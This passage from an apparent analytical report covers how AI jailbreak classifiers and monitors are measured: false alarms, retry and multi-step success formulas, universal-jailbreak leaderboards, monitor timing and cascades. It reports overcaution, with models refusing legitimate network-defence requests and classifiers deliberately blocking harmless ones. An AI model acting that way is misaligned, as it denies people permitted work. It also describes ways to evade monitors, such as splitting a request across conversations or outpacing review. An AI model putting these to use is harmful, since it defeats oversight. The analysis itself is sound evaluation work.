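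Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms close to the 5% budget but greatly reduced detection. With the chat model Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate over the 12 jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Reporting the 96.5% alongside the intended 5% budget would have badly misled readers about performance on live traffic.

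For Llama-2, with thresholds set on ToxicChat, detection fell much further with a false-alarm budget of 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues consider more realistic for deployment.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect (adapted version) | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
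| Perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The perplexity detector's AUROC is barely better than guessing, yet at the 1% budget it caught more jailbreaks than MTK did. It works well on jailbreaks that contain strange strings of text, which score far above almost all harmless prompts, and poorly on fluent ones. The fluent jailbreaks make its AUROC much lower but don't affect how many of the strange ones it catches.

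When a detector misses a family of attacks, a developer can try to fix this by adding similar attacks to its reference examples. With the chat model Llama-3, replacing 200 of MTK's reference examples with such attacks raised its detection of one family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who checked only the family that prompted the fix could easily miss the losses in the others.

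These are research detectors on small chat models, and the study doesn't show how far a commercial classifier's threshold would drift. It also assumes an attacker who only copies published jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker would have more options, which makes the low detection rates more worrying. But the rates count flagged attack prompts, and many of the attacks may have been harmless in practice. When the researchers examined 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

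### Missing operating points

Readers can't check any of this if a paper leaves out the false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym looked for it in 21 published evaluations of defences that try to filter out poisoned documents. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering, and an attacker who can add to that collection can plant false information there.

Kumar and Sahaym count 12 of the 21 evaluations as not reporting a false-positive rate at the operating point they use. Their table has a "no" for only ten, so the total must include some less clear cases. For example, one defence isn't a detector, and the paper on another gives only a target rate. When Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented the second defence with a 1% target, it removed 10.3% of clean documents.

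One experiment showed that a threshold can fail while the ranking of documents stays good. Researchers trained a filter that caught every planted document in a medical collection, where the planted documents were shorter than the real ones. They then padded the planted documents to a normal length with shuffled words.

The filter's AUROC was still 0.953 after this change, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%. The padding had pushed most of the planted documents' scores below the existing threshold, but they were still higher than the scores of most clean documents.

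The experiment was small, with 40 questions per condition, and used a filter the researchers had built themselves. It also tested planted documents, which are a different problem from jailbreaks. But the failure requires only a fixed threshold and an attacker who can shift the scores, so a safety classifier could fail the same way, and a developer who monitored only AUROC might not notice.

### Who gets the false alarms

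An overall false-positive rate also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed. In an invented example, a classifier raises 500 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges, or 0.05%. Only 10,000 of the exchanges are about computer security, but they account for 450 of the false alarms. The false-positive rate is then 4.5% for security questions and about 0.005% for everything else. If false alarms are independent, someone who asks 50 security questions a day has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm that day, compared with about 0.25% for someone who asks 50 other questions.

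A classifier's false-positive rate can be much higher on difficult harmless requests than on ordinary ones. One text classifier in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked harmful requests at a rate 87 percentage points above its rate for ordinary harmless requests, but only 22 points above its rate for difficult harmless ones. If both comparisons used the same harmful requests, its false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult requests.

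People who defend computer networks are particularly exposed to false alarms, because they need to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from the defending side, so every refusal was a false alarm. The study counted refusals by three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B), not by separate safety classifiers.

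The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a system), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%.

The overall figure of 12.2% is probably too high, because the program that identified refusals looked for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. Campbell's blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper also counts partial refusals and vague answers.

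The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

To test this, they rewrote the refused requests without the claim of permission, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the wording, because a model's answers can vary between attempts and it might have answered some of the same requests on a second try. A fairer test would also have resubmitted the requests unchanged.

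### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5. It says it sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic divides cyber use into four categories, and says the margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign requests.

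The margin can also help against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets just past the classifier may get answers only to requests inside the margin, and those answers are unlikely to do harm. A test that counted every such answer as a successful attack would make the system look less safe than it is.

False alarms do less harm if the user still gets a decent answer. When a cyber classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much diversion lowers performance.

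The effect was far larger in independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The safeguards interfered with those tests, and Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The questions are harmless but concern sciences that the safeguards cover, so they are a poor sample of what most users ask, though they may be much closer to what a biology student asks.

Besides moving the threshold, which selects another point on the same ROC curve, a developer can improve the classifier, which gives it a better curve. Anthropic's new cyber classifier, trained after the Amazon report, blocked more of the reported technique but also more routine coding and debugging. The company doesn't say how much more. One would expect this from a lower threshold, although retraining could have the same effect.

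By contrast, the biology update in August reduced diverted requests by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless biology from dual-use research and still generally triggers on harmful content. If so, the ROC curve improved. But the update also deliberately narrowed what the classifier blocks, and a higher threshold alone would have reduced diverted requests too. Anthropic published no detection rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses.

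## Repeated attempts, multi-step harm and the cost of an attack

A detection rate counts each request separately, but an attacker whose request is blocked can send another. Whether a 5% miss rate is reassuring depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how many must succeed.

### What counts as one attempt

An "attempt" can be a single prompt, a conversation, everything someone does from one account, or a campaign, which is everything an attacker does toward one goal. In a hypothetical campaign, someone who wants ransomware opens four accounts, has five conversations on each and sends ten prompts in each conversation, and one of the 200 prompts works.

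| Unit | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Conversation | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Account | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The ransomware's victims care about the last row. A curated test measures something much closer to the first. (Some red-teaming results use yet another unit, vulnerabilities found per thousand queries.)

Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports attack success per agent and per chat for a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants broke all 50 AI agents they attacked (100% per agent), but caused only about one policy violation in every 25 chats (about 4% per chat).

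A success rate per attempt can't always be converted into a success rate per environment. In a test of browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each simulated environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Suppose the test consisted of 2,500 attempts in 25 environments, which fits the sample sizes. The 35 successes could all have come from one environment, or the attacker could have succeeded at least once in all 25.

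Changing the unit from single prompts to conversations can also change which model looks safer. Researchers at Cisco sent 15 commercial models about 30,000 single prompts and attacked them in more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could react to refusals. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single prompts to 73% for conversations. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high level for single prompts to about 8% for conversations, the lowest of any model.

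An attacker who can still use every single-turn prompt can't do worse in a longer conversation, so the fall in Nova's rate suggests that the two tests used different attacks. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

### The retry formula

Let *m* be the probability that the classifier misses one attempt, and suppose that the attacker makes *k* independent attempts and needs only one to get through. As with the items of a curated test, the classifier catches all of them with probability (1 − *m*)ᵏ, so

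P(at least one attempt gets through) = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 tries, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Miss rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

When the result is small, it is roughly *m* × *k*, so a developer who expects ten times as many attempts needs a miss rate about ten times lower to stay equally safe. For a whole system, *m* should be the attack success rate per attempt.

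The formula also helps explain some alarming results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on another Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, or about 21,000 per model. Every model was compromised at least once. If only one attack in 10,000 worked, and each was independent, a model would still have an 88% chance of failing at least once. We should therefore expect a contest of that size to break nearly every model, even those with very good defences.

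Repeated attempts carry a risk for the attacker, because a developer who keeps records can act on the flags they raise. At a miss rate of 5%, the classifier flags 19 attempts on average before it misses one.

### Why attempts aren't independent

Attackers learn from their failures, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. Suppose an attacker's first try has a 1% chance of working, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each later try. After 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 90%, compared with 18% if every try had a 1% chance.

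The formula can also overestimate an attacker's success, because the classifier may catch every attempt at some goals. In another invented case, a classifier misses half of all attempts at 10% of harmful goals and none at the other 90%. Its average miss rate is 5%, as before, but an attacker who makes 20 tries at each goal succeeds on 10% of the goals rather than the 64% the formula gives, and making 200 tries doesn't help.

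This second error, which comes from variation in the miss rate between goals, always makes the formula overestimate the overall success rate, as long as the tries at each goal are independent. Let *M* be the miss rate for a randomly chosen goal, with average *m*. The chance that all *k* tries fail, (1 − *M*)ᵏ, is a convex function of *M*, so its average is at least (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

Repeated attempts can reverse the ranking of two systems when miss rates vary across goals. Suppose system A misses 1% of attempts at every goal, while system B misses every attempt at 2% of goals and none at the rest. On one try, A's overall miss rate is half of B's. After 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has succeeded on 63% of goals against A and 2% against B.

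An attacker gains less from resending the same prompt than from trying a different one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt. Claude carried out the credential theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because nearly all the results were the same, the 25 repetitions were closer to one attempt than to 25 separate ones. In the formula, *k* should count different attacks, not submissions.

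### Testing the formula on Claude

The same Anthropic article gives two figures that can test the formula. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which measures susceptibility to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate after 100 would be 9.5%.

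The figures are too coarse to show that some targets resist every attack. "Roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%, a range that includes the reported 5–6%. Learning and resistant targets may also have both had large effects that partly cancelled out.

Figures for other Claude models are more informative. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

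| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row. Rounding can't explain the gap in the last two rows, because even the lowest one-attempt rates that rounding allows, 0.45% and 0.15%, would give 6.5% and 2.2%. Resistant targets seem to have lowered the rate more than anything the attackers learned raised it.

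A simple model fits the Opus 4.5 figures. In it, each try has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%. This gives a success rate of 4.7% for one try, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. The first and last rates match the reported figures because the model was fitted to them, but the middle one was not fitted and is still close to the reported 33.6%. The fit is only weak evidence that the 37% are unbreakable, because targets that would take 5,000 tries to break would look the same after 100.

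Outsiders can run this check only if a developer publishes success rates for several numbers of attempts. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 didn't show how prompt-injection results changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 reported results only as improvements over earlier models.

Independent testing has filled some of the gap. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks in anywhere from 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Both figures would probably be higher with 100 attacks, but the 15-attack results don't show by how much.

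### Harms that need many correct answers

One success is enough to leak a password. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who can't do them alone needs good answers about all of them. If each answer is useful with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *N* steps is

P(all steps succeed) = *q*ᴺ

With a 60% chance per step and ten steps, that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Repetition now works against the attacker.

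Sharma and colleagues build a slightly richer version of this model in an appendix to the Constitutional Classifiers paper. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time if the answer is as detailed as one from a model without safeguards, 50% of the time if it has half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they give an attacker who faces the classifiers a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The chance of completing a step is then

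0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

| Steps | Without safeguards | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% |

Given these averages, the classifiers would make success over 50 steps about 36,000 times less likely. Sharma and colleagues drew random samples from the model and report a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000.

They present the model as an illustration. They think its inputs are generous to the attacker because the 60% comes from the best of more than 100 participants, who also got feedback on their answers. But they acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, and that people can recover from a bad answer by asking again.

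Recovery turns out to matter enormously. If the attacker can try each step *r* times, the two formulas combine:

P(all steps succeed) = [1 − (1 − *q*)ʳ]ᴺ

If an attacker has a 60% chance of success at each of ten steps, allowing two tries per step raises the chance of completing all ten from 0.6% to 17%. Three tries raise it to 52% and five to 90%. However, the attacker has to recognise which answer is good, and Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise typically can't. The model's estimates are therefore most reassuring for the least skilled attackers. Someone who needs help with only two of the 50 steps, and does the other 48 correctly, has a 59% chance of success with the classifiers in place.

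### One jailbreak for every step

The *N*-step model assumes that an attacker has a separate chance of failing to get each answer. This assumption doesn't hold for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, who can use it at every step.

Suppose that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that works on all ten steps and the other 40% have none. The average success rate per step is 60%, as in the simple example, but the chance that an attacker gets all ten answers is 60%, a hundred times the 0.6% in that example. A red-teaming result that gives only the average can't distinguish the two cases. This is partly why Sharma and colleagues chose to focus on preventing universal jailbreaks, which in their view effectively turn a model into one without safeguards.

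Counting universal jailbreaks therefore gives information that a per-prompt success rate leaves out. It also requires a cut-off for what counts as "universal" and a large number of tests.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that does this for four leading AI systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe building the attacks from 67 components, most adapted from publicly available techniques. The components can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from components that tend to work.

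The researchers tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three-quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

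The totals below appear in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). An attack counts once even if it is universal in several domains.

| System | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
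| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's choices made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The totals also depend on how many attacks the researchers ran, and many of the 448 attacks share components and may exploit the same flaw, so 448 isn't a count of Grok's weaknesses.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak rarely worked. The researchers sent each plain request ten times to each system and got a compliant answer in 17 of 1,440 cases, 15 of them from Grok.

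A jailbreak that just met the three-quarters criterion, and whose failures were independent, would get answers to ten chosen questions in a row only 5.6% of the time. A second jailbreak of the same quality to fall back on would raise that to 52%, though two jailbreaks may well fail on the same difficult questions.

The criterion is also strict because the automated graders missed many successes. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average.

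Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any system, and the graders may be part of the reason. They can't be the whole reason, because the same method found ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 with expert attacks. Biology also seems to be well guarded, since all four systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model produced an answer.

### Between a fixed test and an adaptive one

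Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that change in response to a particular system. They fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance, as in a curated test, and the expert didn't tailor any of them to a system or domain. But few developers can have trained on these exact combinations, which removes much of the advantage they would have on a public benchmark. Trying 1,500 attacks and keeping the best is also a form of search, even if nobody improves the attacks between tries. The test therefore falls between a curated test and a fully adaptive one.

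The position matters a great deal for the two systems with no universal jailbreaks, but hardly at all for Grok and Gemini, because a weaker test was enough to break them. By the rule from curated tests, zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. If the draws were representative of all 100 million combinations, that rate would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

Attacks can still succeed when there are no universal jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) counts successes by harmful request rather than by universal jailbreak. It tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 requests, and found that both models resisted most attacks but not all. One of the successful attacks might be enough for an attacker with a single question.

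FAR.AI pairs the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found attack of these kinds reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Other developers already use all the defences this requires. As with any test on known attacks, a failure is more informative than a pass.

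### What the dollar figures measure

For Grok and Gemini, the headline cost is the average amount spent on random search per universal jailbreak found. The search found none for the other two systems, so Timm and colleagues instead report a statistical lower bound on the cost. They calculate the highest rate of universal jailbreaks at which the search would have had at most a 95% chance of finding one, then how much an attacker would expect to spend at that rate.

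The $14,200 bound therefore depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. In the paper's breakdown by domain, Grok's biology safeguards get the same bound as Fable 5's because the search found no successful attack on either. If the researchers had tried twice as many attacks without success, the bound would have roughly doubled, although the systems would have been no safer.

The bound may also be too high. Timm and colleagues model one attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests and another who first screens each candidate on eight. They give both attackers the same bound, but the second would drop nearly every candidate after eight requests. Their formula seems to imply a bound up to 13 times lower for this attacker, or around $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be ahead, but by much less than the hundredfold gap FAR.AI advertises.

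Even where the search succeeded, the estimated price of an attack depends on how it is calculated. For Grok's cyber safeguards, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24. The paper's fuller model, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works, gives $206 with screening and $954 without. (FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, which conflicts with the paper's result for biology.) The systems ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than the prices.

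These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the cost of building them. Most people would have to pay more to find a first jailbreak, but copying it afterwards costs almost nothing. Ease of discovery is therefore only one part of how serious a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scores it separately from ease of deployment.

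An attacker can also choose which system to attack. If several systems could give the same help, the attacker only has to break the easiest one, so a developer that makes its own system a hundred times harder to break may mostly send attackers to a competitor.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures an attacker's effort in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies reports that his team at the institute had got past the safeguards of every model it had tried to break, but that the work had become much slower. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

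Part of that difference comes from what the team already knew. It broke the first model with a public attack it already had, so the ten minutes measure how long it took to apply a known method, while the second figure probably includes the time spent finding a new one. Davies calls time a pretty rough metric. It also depends on the attacker's skill. As his team improves, it should break the same safeguards faster, and a beginner might never break them.

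Time is more useful for comparing attacks by the same team. Davies reports that breaking one model took around five hours for a narrow class of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

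"Every model broken" and "no universal jailbreaks found" can both be true of the same system. Davies's team spends much of its time looking for new attacks, while FAR.AI mostly recombined old ones. The team's record is a good reason to doubt that a search without adaptive attacks would have found every successful attack. But it isn't evidence that anyone has broken Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Davies's talk.

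## How the surrounding system changes what a detection is worth

The effort an attack takes also depends on what the developer has built around the classifier. Two companies could run the same classifier at the same threshold and prevent very different amounts of harm. One might score whole conversations and withhold each answer until scoring finishes, while the other might score single messages and send its staff a weekly list of the worst ones.

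### What the classifier sees

Wang and colleagues distinguish classifiers that judge single tokens, whole prompts or answers, and whole conversations. The difference matters when an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A customer who wants a restaurant chain's secret sauce recipe could ask whether the sauce contains anchovies, then whether it contains sugar, and so on. No single message is worth flagging, but together the answers reveal the recipe. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss this, however well it scored on a benchmark of single messages.

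If the customer spreads the questions over several conversations, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss the pattern too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists this among the remaining risks of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) OpenAI judged the risk low because of an experiment in which people without a background in biosafety took hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents. Average scores for the first biological agent were 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. For the second, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

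The experiment is evidence against a large effect within an hour. But according to the same system card, someone would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm, which leaves far more time to piece answers together.

An AI agent also handles text that its user never typed, such as web pages. OpenAI monitors ChatGPT Agent's live traffic with classifiers that scan user messages, external tool calls and the final answer. FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours before launch. It considered monitoring the model's reasoning more robust than monitoring only the final output, but warned that the system relied so heavily on this monitoring that it could be a single point of failure.

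### When the verdict arrives

Checking an answer before the user sees it gives the most protection but makes everyone wait. For GPT-5, if OpenAI has already flagged a user, it may withhold each answer until its monitor has checked it. In other cases the monitor can run while the model is writing and cut the answer off, so the user may keep whatever has appeared by then.

ChatGPT Agent had a related gap. Users could briefly see forbidden biological content in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought this content was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. A test that checked only final answers would count these cases as complete successes for the monitor.

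A monitor can also flag an exchange after the model has answered. In this invented timeline, an attacker needs 40 answers and the monitor checks each exchange after it ends.

| Time | Event | Answers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | The attacker asks a harmful question and gets an answer | 1 |
| Day 1, 10:05 | The monitor correctly flags the exchange | 1 |
| Day 1, 18:00 | The attacker has asked four more questions | 5 |
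| Day 2, 11:00 | A reviewer confirms the flag and closes the account | 5 |

The flag prevented nothing if the attacker needed only the first answer. If they needed all 40, it stopped them 35 short, unless they open another account. An attacker who knows about the delay could also ask all 40 questions on the first afternoon. The developer should therefore compare the review time with the fastest someone could ask the questions, rather than with the usual pace.

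A monitor that looks for campaigns can work with a fairly low detection rate. If it has a 30% chance of flagging each harmful exchange, independently of the others, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But a jailbreak that fools the monitor every time would hide the whole campaign.

OpenAI tested its enforcement on two days of red-teaming traffic. Every active red-teamer reached the human review queue, and staff banned their accounts. This was probably an easy test, because red-teamers send many attacks in a short time and have little reason to fear a ban.

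### What a flag does

Blocking is only one response to a flag. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. This changes the formula for attack success. Let *d* be the detection rate, *s* the share of unflagged attacks that obtain the harmful result, and *s*′ the share of flagged attacks that obtain it from the weaker model. Then

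attack success rate = (1 − *d*) × *s* + *d* × *s*′

Suppose that the classifier catches 95% of attacks (*d*), and that an attack succeeds 40% of the time against the main model (*s*) and 10% of the time against a weaker model (*s*′). If the system blocked every flagged request, 2% of attacks would succeed. If it sent flagged requests to the weaker model instead, 11.5% would succeed. Most of those would be attacks that the classifier caught, although the weaker model's help may be less useful.

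A company can respond differently to similar flags on the same model. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped switching users to a weaker model. It now blocks high-risk messages from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, unless they have joined a programme for trusted security professionals. For customers whose data it does keep, it relies on monitoring usage and acting against malicious users later. The detection rate of these classifiers would therefore measure the share of harmful messages that are blocked for some customers, but only the share that might be investigated for others.

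### Combining classifiers

In a cascade, one classifier passes suspicious items to another, and the system blocks an item only if both flag it. Let *d*₁ be the detection rate of the first stage, and let *d*₂ be the share of the harmful items it passes on that the second stage flags. Then

detection rate of the cascade = *d*₁ × *d*₂

If the first stage of a cascade detects 98% of harmful content and the second detects 90% of what the first passes on, the cascade detects 88.2%. Improving the second stage can't raise that above 98%, because the second stage never receives the 2% that the first misses.

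The 90% has to be measured on harmful items that the first stage passed on. If it was measured on all harmful items, the cascade's detection rate could be anywhere from 88% to 90%. It would be 88% if the two stages miss entirely different items, and 90% if the second stage also misses everything the first one misses.

Cascades lose some detection but can remove many false alarms. If the first stage flags 5% of acceptable items, the second flags 1%, and their errors are independent, the cascade flags 0.05%. If the second stage flags only items that the first also flags, the cascade flags 1%.

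Classifiers can also work in parallel, with the system blocking an item if either flags it. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. For two layers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between their misses,

joint miss rate = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both layers miss |
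|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' misses almost doubles the joint miss rate. Some correlation is likely if the layers share training data or a policy. An adaptive attacker makes joint misses more common by searching for attacks that get past both layers. Running the layers in parallel also adds false alarms. If each layer flags 1% of acceptable items, together they flag up to 2%.

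### Recall figures for OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI uses two monitors in sequence to catch dangerous biology requests. A fast classifier passes exchanges about biology to a reasoning model, which decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. The system card gives the detection rate of each, which it calls "recall". OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 and also counted how many red-team attacks they would have blocked.

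| Result | What the monitor had to detect | Test set | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.0% | Any biology-related content (first stage) | A sample meant to represent live traffic, with synthetic labels | Set to detect at least 95% |
| 83.8% | Dangerous biology content (second stage) | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases, labelled by biology experts | Not stated |
| 58 of 60 | Jailbreaks that worked on GPT-5 | Ten examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak from a Gray Swan competition | Not stated |

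The 96.0% detection rate is mostly a design choice, since OpenAI picked the threshold to get at least 95%. The share of flagged exchanges that weren't about biology, 26.3% at this threshold, is more informative.

The 83.8% comes from a deliberately difficult test, so the monitor may well do better on ordinary harmful requests. But an attacker who adapts to the monitor could still evade it more often than in the test.

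The cascade's detection rate for dangerous requests may be higher or lower than 80.4%, the product of 96.0% and 83.8%. The 96.0% figure is the detection rate for all biology, including homework questions, and a disguised request for a weapon may look less or more like biology than homework does.

The same problem arises with the model's own refusals. ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. If its failures were independent of the monitor's misses, and its 12.1% failure rate and the monitor's 16.2% miss rate applied to the same prompts, 2.0% of prompts would get past both (12.1% × 16.2%). Neither condition is likely to hold, so readers need the monitor's detection rate on prompts that have already drawn an unsafe response from the model.

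The 58 out of 60 result is closer to that. OpenAI attributes the two misses to its grading rules, which had wrongly counted harmless answers as jailbreaks. If so, the monitor caught all 58 real jailbreaks. But these were variations on only six kinds of jailbreak. Counting each kind as one trial, six detections out of six give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the miss rate, compared with 5% if all 58 were independent.

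The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI said it was patching the jailbreak, and that anyone developing it on the live service would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

OpenAI's descriptions of its later cyber monitors don't include a recall figure. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. The company had used those campaigns to check changes to the safeguards, so this result is closer to a regression test than to an estimate of how the system handles new attacks. The UK institute separately developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

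### How the system changes the attacker

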